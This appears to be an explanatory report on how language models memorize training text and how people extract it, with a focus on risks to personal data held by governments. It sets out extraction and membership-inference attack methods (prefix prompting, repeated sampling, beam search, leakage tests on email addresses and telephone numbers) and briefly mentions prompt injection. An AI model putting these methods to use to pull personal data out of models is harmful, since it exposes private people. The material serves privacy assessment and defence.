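# How much sensitive data language models memorize, and what it means for government use

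## How text gets into a language model and how it can come out

A large language model is a statistical program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots, drafting assistants and document-search tools all rely on this operation. Developers train these models on huge collections of writing, much of it copied from the public internet, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its collection word for word. This matters particularly to governments because they hold records on people who mostly could not refuse to supply them, and their staff now use language models to draft, summarise and search. Whether a confidential text can resurface depends heavily on how it reached the model, and training is only one of the routes.

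### Training and answering

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and sometimes single characters. During training, the developer's software feeds the model a passage of real text and compares the model's probabilities for each next token with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model) so that the real token gets a higher probability next time. This loop runs for thousands or millions of rounds, according to *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board's expert programme.

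A trained model stores parameters rather than separate documents, so nobody can look up a family's name in it and delete the entry. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that this makes it hard to exercise the legal rights to see, correct or erase one's data when a model has been trained on it.

Developers usually train language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines fine-tuning as adapting a pretrained model to a specific task or domain. A benefits office might fine-tune a model on ten years of its own decision letters so that new drafts follow its house style.

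When somebody uses the finished model, their text is the prompt. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some systems always take the likeliest token; others draw at random according to the probabilities. The chance that a whole passage comes out is its generation probability, the product of the steps:

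P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability that a model generates a given passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it can shrink quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one half, the whole passage has less than one chance in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, the chance is about 60%. So luck is a poor explanation when a model reliably produces a long and unusual passage exactly.

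### Four places a letter can sit

Suppose a caseworker in a town's family-services department writes a letter that names a mother and two children, gives their address, and explains why the department is keeping their file open.

The letter can enter the public web text used in pretraining if, for example, a clerk attaches it to a council agenda by mistake and a crawler copies the page. Anyone who can send prompts to the resulting model could then try to extract the letter, which for a public chatbot means almost everyone. The town would struggle to find out whether the letter was in the training data, because developers of models such as GPT-4 keep their training sets secret, as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) notes.

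Fine-tuning puts the letter into a model deliberately. When the department trains a drafting tool on its archive, the possible attackers are the people with access to that tool. They could be colleagues who have no reason to see this family's file, or the public if the town puts the tool on its website. The model might repeat the letter. It might also reveal only that the family was in the archive, which does nearly as much damage. Whether a web page was in the training data is rarely a secret, but the existence of a child-protection file can be exactly what needs to be kept secret.

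The caseworker might instead paste the letter into a chatbot and ask for simpler wording. Answering a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the model does not memorize the letter at that point, but the provider now has a copy. Barberá notes that providers may log a user's input and the response to find errors, and may add such text to a later training set, often after filtering and anonymization. As with other stored records, an intruder could get into the account, an employee could read the copy, or a court could demand the logs. An outsider could extract the letter by prompting the model only if the provider trained on it. Some chatbots also have a "memory" feature, which saves things a user said and inserts them into later conversations. KC and colleagues distinguish this from memorization because users can review and delete the saved notes.

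Finally, the letter can be among the documents a model is given when it answers a question. Many office assistants search an organisation's files and add the relevant ones to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The letter never enters the model's parameters, but the model can quote it perfectly because the text is in the prompt. According to NIST, a user can often extract database rows or the text of a PDF just by asking, even if the material was supplied only for a general summary. The person most likely to do this is a colleague whose search permissions are wider than their job requires. An outsider without an account on the system can also try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document or web page that the assistant will read.

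A model that memorized nothing would therefore protect the letter in pretraining and fine-tuning, but not the copies in the provider's logs or the search index.

### Memorization, extraction and membership

A model has memorized a training text when it gives that text a far higher probability than comparable text outside its training data. An example is a model that rates a sentence with a family's true address a million times more likely than the same sentence with a made-up address of the same kind.

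Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text by prompting it. For example, a stranger types the opening line of a memorized letter, and the model outputs the family's name and street.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a model can hold a sequence in its parameters without reliably producing it under any prompt. They also warn that a model can produce a sequence it has not memorized. If someone pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks it to repeat the text, it will return an exact copy whether or not the letter was in its training data. This is why the definition of memorization includes a comparison with text from outside the training data.

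Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The simplest version, which NIST describes, classifies a record as training data if the model's error in predicting it is below a fixed threshold. The attacker must already have the record, so they learn only whether it was in the training data. KC and colleagues give the example of a model built from hospital data, where learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person was a patient.

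Any such test makes mistakes, and two rates describe how well it works. The true-positive rate is the share of training records the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags. If a test flags 300 of 1,000 letters from the training archive and 10 of 1,000 letters from elsewhere, its true-positive rate is 30% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

How reliable this test is depends heavily on how many people the attacker checks. In a town of 100,000 families, 500 of them in the archive, it would correctly flag 150 families and wrongly flag 995, so about 13% of the flagged families would actually be in the archive. An attacker who already suspects one particular family can trust a positive result much more than one who checks the whole town.

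AUC summarizes a test's performance in a single number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An AUC of 0.7 means that if you pick one training letter and one outside letter at random, the training letter gets the higher score seven times in ten. Because AUC averages over every possible threshold, a test with a mediocre AUC can still identify a few families' letters almost with certainty.

According to *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorize private details, memorization scores and attacks all compare the model's probability for the sensitive tokens with some reference. Extraction also depends on the prompt, how the software picks tokens, and the number of attempts. A failed extraction attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or stopped too early.

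### The GPT-2 extraction

The first large demonstration came from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). Many people then assumed that a model trained on a very large, de-duplicated collection would not memorize individual documents. The team tested GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, roughly 200 words, and ranked them by six measures, most of which compared GPT-2's probability for a text with a reference such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. They took 1,800 samples from the top of the rankings, searched for them on the web by hand, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorized text, and the best combination of methods found memorized text in 67% of the samples it selected.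 Forty-six samples named individuals outside the news, and 32 held contact details, half of them belonging to private persons. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes a prompt, beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", that returned a real person's full name, telephone number, email and physical address. Some of the recovered text had already disappeared from the web pages it came from. The team called their count an extremely loose lower bound. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* later supported this by showing that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

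### Why some texts and not others

Training rewards memorization. Carlini and colleagues observe that a model would perform the training task perfectly if it learned the correct next token for every passage in its training set. Models fall well short of that. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on text it had not seen, though this average concealed outlier passages that the model had memorized.

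Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. Carlini and colleagues found a web page that listed the same Reddit links repeatedly, and they had GPT-2 write 10,000 continuations of the links' shared opening. Of the links they examined, the largest version produced every one that occurred 33 times or more and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. All of this repetition was inside one document, so removing duplicate documents would not have helped. A case file in which forty letters repeat one family's name and address contains similar repetition.

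A model can copy text that appears only once in its training data, though. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined what Comma, an open model, writes when given no cue. In 1,767 outputs, the model copied at least 50 tokens in a row from its training data. The opening of the copied stretch typically occurred 25 times in that data, and in 40% of cases at least 100 times, but in 18% it occurred exactly once. Half of the full copied stretches occurred only once. This may be a concern for official letters, which tend to start with stock wording shared by thousands of letters and then move on to details that appear in only one.

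The evidence on distinctive text is messier. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), reviewing earlier work on language models, reports several studies in which rare or atypical texts turn up among memorized ones more often than their numbers would suggest. Two other results point the opposite way:

- *Memory Dial* (2026), which trains models with an adjustable memorization setting, found that sequences made of common tokens were easier to memorize than rare ones at every setting.
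- *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used training data without duplicate sequences, and the texts its models memorized consistently were the predictable, easily compressed ones.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what researchers count. If they count exact reproductions, predictable text looks more memorized, because a model needs to store little to complete it. If they measure how far a text's probability is above a baseline, unusual text looks more memorized. The same effect appears within the GPT-2 search, where ranking samples against two smaller versions of GPT-2 turned up 13 and 10 random-looking strings, while ranking them against the compression program turned up one. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies "recitation" of duplicated sequences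 and "recollection" of rare ones separately, which seems sensible. In the caseworker's letter, the unpredictable parts are the ones that matter. GPT-2 had memorized a random 87-character string that occurred ten times in a single document, and a case number is much shorter.

Model size also affects memorization. A medium-sized GPT-2 reproduced some of the Reddit links that the largest one did, and the smallest reproduced none when given only the links' shared opening. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorization rises steadily as models grow, but that it differs widely between model families and that a more capable model does not necessarily memorize more. An agency therefore cannot rank two products for this risk by size or quality alone.

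How much memorized text comes out also depends on what the person prompting the model already knows. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. NIST notes more generally that extraction works better for an attacker who already has more of the text. If the text is a letter about a family, an estranged relative is therefore more dangerous than a stranger, because the relative is likely to know more of what it contains.

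Someone who assures the town that the letter is safe may have any of these routes in mind, and the assurance could rest on very different things. It could rest on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what training can absorb from any one text. It could also rest on a system design that keeps the letter out of reach, a signed contract, or just a test in which someone tried to get the letter out and failed. In each case, the question is what backs the promise that the text will stay confidential.

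## Wikipedia passages and books in OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1: what counts as memorized

Most developers who publish a memorization figure for a language model use the same test. They take a 100-token passage from the training data and split it into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, each about 37 words long. They give the model the prefix, generate a continuation by picking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), and check whether it matches the suffix exactly. The published figure is the share of passages that match.

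A town could run the same test on its caseworker's letter by giving the model the first half of a paragraph and checking whether it produces the second. Cooper and colleagues argue that neither result would show much by itself about whether the model memorized the letter, because producing a text is different from having memorized it.

### Why a match is not enough

A chatbot repeating a pasted letter on request is the clearest example of copying that doesn't show memorization. Researchers measured this kind of copying by asking a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data, to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word. It exactly copied 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training data ended. Testing only the first set could have led someone to report a 70% extraction rate.

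Nobody would use that as a serious test, but a published method has a related weakness. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed searching by computer for odd-looking prompts that make a model output a target sentence, and counting the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly loosened version on Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta. It found short enough prompts for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The Brunson prompt only just qualified, at 22 tokens for a 23-token sentence, and it contained several of the sentence's words. So the method can produce a false positive, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

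Official letters could cause the same error, because many of them end with the same sentence about the right to appeal, and a capable model could complete it in a letter it had never seen.

### The matched comparison

The remedy is to run the same test on similar texts that the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a procedure with a stated error rate:

1. Choose the passages to test. These are the candidates.
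2. Choose control passages of the same kind, with the same source, format and length, from after the date on which the training data ends.
3. Score every passage in the same way. The score is the probability that the model gives the suffix after reading the prefix. Software can compute it in a single pass over the text, without generating anything.
4. Decide in advance how often the test may wrongly call an unseen passage memorized, for example 0.1% of the time.
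5. Sort the control scores and use a high one as the threshold. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, it is the fifth-highest.
6. Call a candidate memorized only if it scores above the threshold.

The error rate follows from a counting argument. Suppose a candidate is really unseen text. Nothing then distinguishes it from the 5,000 controls, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. It can beat the fifth-highest control only by landing in one of the top five places, and the chance of that is 5 in 5,001. With N controls and the Kth-highest control score as the threshold, the general rule is:

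false-positive rate ≤ K / (N + 1)

With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-positive rate anyone can state is 1 in 5,001, however high a candidate scores. The stated rate is an average over possible sets of controls, so when it is 0.1%, the true rate for a particular set of 5,000 will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%.

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be as unseen text, the threshold is too low and the test finds memorization that isn't there. The threshold is too high if some controls quote text from the training data, and the test then misses real memorization. Because a failed attempt proves little, the test is inconclusive for any candidate below the threshold, and the method gives only a minimum for how much a model has memorized.

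### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from its training data, all from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023. They used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. Each passage had a 50-token prefix, and they tried suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 377 of the training passages (7.54%). The false-positive rate, measured on the control passages, was 1.84%, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 training passages (0.74%), and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. Even that rate is too high, because it comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain older text.

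The longer test produces a tenth as many matches, but each one is much better evidence of memorization. Length is only a rough guide to the strength of that evidence, because ten tokens of a telephone number are far harder to guess than ten tokens of a stock phrase.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no, so the team also used the probability the model assigned to each suffix, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The threshold for 10-token suffixes was 0.95, so the model had to be nearly certain of the whole suffix. The threshold for 50-token suffixes was only 0.0000089, because unseen text almost never scores even that high. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the team estimated that the model had memorized 2.64% of the passages when tested on 50-token suffixes and 1.06% when tested on 10-token suffixes. The 50-token estimate is more than three times the greedy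 decoding result.

The team found that twelve of the 5,000 control passages contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest threshold the controls allowed, the memorization rate was 0.44% with those twelve included and 3.06% without them. Checking the controls is tedious, and a busy evaluator would be tempted to skip it.

The team also used the cleaned controls to compare model sizes. With a 0.1% limit on false positives and slightly different generation settings, the rates were 2.74% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.68% for the 13-billion one and 3.70% for the 32-billion one. The rates for the two larger models differed clearly only when the team allowed more false positives.

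### Four books in Llama 3.1

An agency usually worries more about particular documents than about averages. To address this, the team scored whole books with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model. They chose four books from Books3, a collection in the model's training data, and paired each with a book the same author published after the training data ended in December 2023. They slid a 100-token window along each book, using the first half of each window as the prefix and the second half as the suffix, so that many overlapping windows covered each character. They then measured the share of the book's characters that fell in at least one suffix scoring above the threshold.

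The team first had to remove quotations from the later book in each pair, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*. It then set the pair's threshold at the highest score left in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share memorized | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
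|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none | – |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ is tiny, but over 50 tokens it averages about 38% per token. Stretches of 50 tokens with a higher probability covered more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but there were none in the later Dan Brown novel's own prose.

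The evidence for books is weaker than for Wikipedia. Overlapping windows from one book aren't independent samples, so this experiment has no false-positive rate, and each threshold comes from a single control book. If *The Secret of Secrets* is unusually hard to predict, the 68.5% is too high. The last column shows that most of the memorized text clears the threshold by a wide margin, which is some reassurance.

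*Killer Instinct* came from the same collection, and only one of its windows exceeded the threshold. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) conclude that no broad statement about memorization holds for every model and text. An agency therefore can't infer from one document that another is safe, even if the same model was trained on both.

### How many tries it takes

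A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be good evidence of memorization although nobody will ever see it come out by chance. If each try produces the passage with probability p, a single try misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this probability to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. For p = 0.001, that is 2,995 tries, which a person with a script could run in an afternoon. For p = 10⁻²¹, it is about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

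Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractable" only if the matched comparison shows that the model memorized it and some procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing it within 100,000 tries, a number they considered realistic. This requires a probability of about 0.00003 per try. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable verbatim and 18.7% near-verbatim, allowing up to five tokens of difference per suffix. More than half of the novel was memorized but not extractable by random sampling.

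In some respects these numbers overstate what an attacker could do. The limit of 100,000 tries applies to each passage, and each try starts with the 50 tokens just before the passage, so the testers needed a copy of the book to extract pieces of it. They also knew the true passage, whereas a stranger who got it once in 100,000 tries would have to pick it out from 99,999 other outputs.

The 95% cutoff has the opposite problem. Under it, a passage with p = 0.00001 counts as out of reach, even though 100,000 tries would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. With p = 0.000001, the chance is still about 10%. The family in the caseworker's letter would mind that risk, even if a novelist might not.

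### A cheaper search

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to look for memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) adapted beam search, an old search method, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The software keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the best 20 results and repeats. At the last step it returns up to 800 complete continuations. The search takes about as much computation as 20 random samples.

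This works because memorized text consists mostly of the tokens the model rates most likely. For a 50-token suffix to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must average at least about 87% each, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's most likely token. A search that keeps 20 high-probability candidates at each step is unlikely to drop such a suffix.

The standard greedy test found exact matches for 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Counting every passage that had at least a 0.001 chance of being reproduced exactly raised this to 1.42%, and allowing up to five tokens of difference raised it to 2.57%, so the standard test had caught fewer than a quarter of the passages at risk. Match rates for control passages from after the training cutoff stayed near zero throughout, so the extra matches aren't just a product of looser rules.

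Small differences can decide whether a passage counts as memorized. For *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues found in their beam-search paper that 1,606 passages reached the 0.001 level only when near-copies were allowed, and 1,289 of these had no chance of being reproduced exactly. Typical differences were as small as a space after a dash. A five-token difference is harder to judge in an official letter, because a copy with different commas still reveals everything, while one with a different house number gives the wrong address.

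The search recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim from Llama 3.1 70B, and 17.1% near-verbatim. Some of this text, covering 2.3% of the book, would probably not have appeared in 100,000 random tries. An attacker who didn't know the book couldn't tell which of 800 continuations was right, but taking the most probable one each time would have recovered 13.6% near-verbatim. The search needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which anyone running a downloaded model has but users of a commercial chatbot usually don't. Researchers have extracted books from chatbots by other means.

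### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Some researchers doubt that a model's ability to reproduce a text is good evidence that it was trained on that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They collected every document opening for which a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 openings. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them.

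A much harsher filter deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with the collected passages. This removed about 31% of the training data, but the new model still completed about 1% of the passages.

Much of the text that survived deletion was formulaic, such as a genealogy site's question about where a family came from, with only the surname changed, and stock citations to a study-guide site. Under the strictest filter, the remaining text was mostly patterns that a model can continue without memorizing them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and likewise found that many of the completed texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

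Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took three recent texts and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, for example by replacing half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. After being fine-tuned on the corrupted versions of one text, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original exactly.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the model had in effect seen the deleted passages, because near-duplicates stayed in the training data. They reason that a model trained on a copy of a paragraph with one word changed has seen the paragraph, so a successful completion shows memorization of the near-duplicate and is not a counterexample. They add that the failure of one test has no bearing on claims based on another test with proper controls.

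The two teams, which both include Percy Liang of Stanford, disagree more about what "in the training data" means than about the facts. Liu and colleagues report finding near-duplicates for every surviving passage they looked up, and they saw no case of a model creatively generating a removed text. A matched comparison screens out predictable text such as the Roman numerals, because an unseen list of numerals would score just as high. For long and distinctive text, then, reproduction well above the controls remains good evidence of memorization. The reply assumes that somebody can search the training data for near-duplicates, which outsiders can't do when the developer keeps the data secret.

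For a town, the more important finding is that a model can still reproduce a document after the town deletes it and retrains. Suppose the mother in the caseworker's letter asks the town to erase the letter, and the town deletes the file and retrains its drafting tool. If three follow-up letters with the same paragraphs remain in the archive, the new model may still complete the deleted letter. The town would have to find and remove every version.

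### What this changes in a risk assessment

An agency needs to know both how much a model has memorized and how much someone can extract from it. The extractable share measures present exposure for a given kind of access and number of tries. The memorized share is closer to what could come out if someone copied the model or found a better search method. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the extractable share was 12.3% and the memorized share was 68.5%, so a supplier who reports only the extractable share leaves out most of the memorized text.

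Copyright lawyers face the same distinction. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these disputes. European courts have reached different conclusions. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training pictures. Whatever test the courts settle on, an agency shouldn't adopt it, because copyright law is meant to protect works, and even a single leaked address can put a family at risk.

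A limit on queries helps, but it needs to apply to everyone's combined queries. Suppose the archive holds many letters that each have a 0.001 chance of coming out when someone types the right opening. One colleague with 100 queries has about a 10% chance of getting one. Thirty colleagues with 100 queries each have a 95% chance between them, by the same formula with n = 3,000. No workable limit is low enough to protect a letter that the model reproduces half the time.

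An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own letters is well placed to run the matched comparison itself. The letters in the archive are the candidates, and letters the same office wrote after training are nearly ideal controls. Staff would have to leave out new letters about families already in the archive, because those letters repeat old text and would raise the threshold. They would also need the model's token probabilities, which the agency should ask for before it signs a contract. A high score could give the agency good reason to reject a model, but a low score wouldn't show that the letters are safe.

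## Email addresses and telephone numbers in the Pythia models: does leakage grow with size?

A telephone number could be enough for someone to find the family in the caseworker's letter, and it is so short that findings about 50-token passages may not apply to it. Several studies from 2026 tested models directly on email addresses and telephone numbers. Larger models mostly produced more of them, but the researchers disagree about whether the models had memorized these identifiers or could infer them from the prompt.

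### The 2023 result on model size

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* provides the best-known evidence that memorization grows with model size. It tested the GPT-Neo family, four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The study gave each model about 500,000 passages from the Pile, leaving off the last 50 tokens of each, and counted how many the model completed exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised that share by 19 percentage points.

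To check whether this growth came only from larger models being better at predicting text in general, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different web collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did not score higher than smaller ones.

The team picked many passages that occur often in the Pile, so the 19 points don't describe ordinary text. Of randomly chosen 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% and the smallest model 4%. Prompt length mattered about as much as model size. Of the repeated passages, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one.

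### Pythia and 500 documents

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, asked the same question about identifiers. The models were Pythia, an open family from 2023 whose developers also trained it on the Pile. Maricato turned to individual documents because scores averaged over many documents did no better than a classifier that never queried the model. The test used 500 documents from the training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number:

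1. Give the model the 64 tokens that come just before the identifier.
2. Generate 32 continuations by random sampling.
3. Check whether any of the 32 contains the exact identifier.
4. Repeat the test with a mismatched prefix, which is text from an unrelated context.
5. Count the document as leaked only if the true prefix produced the identifier and the mismatched one did not.

The mismatched prefix removes strings that a model writes in almost any context, such as the public address of a large mailing list. This removed about 6% of the identifiers at every model size.

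Leakage grew with model size, from 5.6% of the documents at 410 million parameters to 8.4% at 1 billion, 12.8% at 2.8 billion and 16.6% (83 documents) at 6.9 billion. In the largest model, email addresses leaked more often than telephone numbers, at 21.3% against 9.5%. That model leaked 35.8% of the identifiers when the prefix was program code, markup or a configuration file, compared with 12.1% when it was ordinary prose. The prose figure, which is the one to compare with official letters, was 4.0% in the smallest model.

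A separate test of Pythia gave similar results for email addresses. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, hand-checked 483 identifiers from the Pile, including some IP addresses. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of preceding text and generated one continuation with greedy decoding. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly. The table compares their results for email addresses and telephone numbers with Maricato's.

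| Parameters | Documents leaked, 32 tries each (of 500) | Email addresses, one try each (of 214) | Telephone numbers, one try each (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 5.6% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 billion | 8.4% | 12.6% | 2.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 12.8% | 19.6% | 1.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 16.6% | 19.6% | 4.2% |

Leakage of telephone numbers shows no trend with model size, but 4.2% is only six telephone numbers, too few to show much of a trend. Leakage of email addresses stops rising at 2.8 billion parameters.

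All of these percentages apply to an attacker who already has the text that comes before the identifier. This condition is demanding but not unrealistic. Suppose the town publishes the caseworker's letter by mistake, a crawler copies it, and the town then replaces it with a version that has the telephone number blacked out. Anyone who reads the corrected version has the kind of prefix Maricato used, but a stranger who knows only the mother's name would not have it.

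Maricato's rule also favors the attacker, because one success in 32 tries is enough to count a document as leaked. If the model has a 2% chance of producing a telephone number on each try, the document will count as leaked in nearly half of such tests, but the attacker would still have to pick the right number out of 32 answers. This matters less for email addresses, since Subramani and colleagues got almost 20% of them on the first try.

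### Removing duplicates

Because repetition drives memorization, developers often remove duplicate text before training. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that, in models trained on a different web collection, deleting repeated 50-token strings cut exact completions from 3.6% to 1.2% for text that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times. Deletion did not help with text that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because no method finds every near-copy in hundreds of gigabytes.

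Maricato found that removing near-duplicate documents from the training data did not measurably reduce the leakage of identifiers. Pythia's developers trained a second version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. It leaked identifiers from 14.0% of the 500 documents, against 12.8% for the standard model. When identifiers that the mismatched prefix also produced are included, 77 came out of both models, 9 only out of the standard model and 13 only out of the deduplicated one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

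Maricato warns against drawing conclusions about deduplication from this result. A test of 500 documents would miss a reduction of a few percentage points. The deduplicated collection also held only 207 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion in the original, but the developers trained both models for the same total number of tokens. The model trained on deduplicated data therefore went through it about one and a half times, which may have cancelled the benefit.

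Deduplication would also leave in forty different letters that repeat one family's telephone number, since the letters are not duplicates of one another. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell the town "we removed duplicates" while leaving repeated telephone numbers in the training data.

Removing identifiers before training is more direct, and Subramani and colleagues recommend it. They estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million real email addresses. Their detector identifies email addresses fairly well, but of the 1.28 million strings it flagged as telephone numbers without a country code, only about 278,000 were likely to be real. One false alarm was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that starts with a Dallas area code. They did not measure how many real identifiers the detector missed, so we don't know how many would remain after filtering. Filtering out telephone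 numbers would also leave other sensitive text in place, such as a sentence explaining why the department is keeping a family's file open.

### Inferring an address from a name

A model can produce a correct email address that was not in its training data. If the text reads "Contact Anna Berg, Riverton Council", then anna.berg@riverton.gov is an obvious guess. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of identifiers are guesses of this kind.

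The study tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on almost 49,000 web pages in 32 languages. Each page came from the models' training data and contained a name, an email address and a telephone number. Each model was given the 100 tokens before an identifier and had one try at reproducing it. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers, and the smallest reproduced 0.23% and 0.03%.

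The team then scored how much of each identifier the prompt already contained. For an email address, they took the longest run of characters that the name part shares with the prompt, did the same for the domain without its ending, and averaged the two, weighted by length. Anna Berg's address scores 1.0. Email addresses the largest model got right scored 0.90 on average, and those it got wrong scored 0.50. Below a score of 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the correct telephone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two.

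Their comparison with unseen data is even more persuasive. The team collected another 16,826 examples with email addresses that were not in the training data. At any given score, the models recovered these addresses about as often as those they had trained on. If the models were relying on memorization, they should have recovered the training addresses more often.

When the prompt gave only a person's name and asked for the email address, at most about 0.1% of the answers were right, and most of the right ones were Gmail addresses built from the name.

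### Does a mismatched prefix rule out inference?

A mismatched prefix doesn't rule out inference. In the example of Anna Berg's address, the true prefix contains her name and employer, and the model completes the address. The mismatched prefix, say a paragraph about printer drivers, contains neither, so the model doesn't produce the address. Maricato's rule would count this as a leak even if the model had never seen the address. It would also count a leak if the address appeared earlier in the 64 tokens and the model copied it, and Maricato reports no check for either case. Maricato asserts that a model cannot produce an identifier from outside its training data by chance, but tested no such identifiers, and the results of Luo and colleagues contradict the claim for addresses built from names.

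Leakage that grows with model size does not by itself show that larger models memorize more. A larger model is also better at spotting that a council's addresses follow a pattern, and the hits that Luo and colleagues attribute to such patterns became more frequent as their models grew. The 2023 study could separate this skill from memorization because it had GPT-2 as a comparison, but nobody has published a similar control for identifiers in Pythia.

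Filtering out prompts with cue scores above 0.5 can discard addresses the model has memorized. For example, k7wx@riverton.gov is impossible to guess, but it scores at least 0.67 if the prompt mentions Riverton, because the domain is longer than the name part. The near-zero recovery below 0.5 is therefore a lower bound on memorization.

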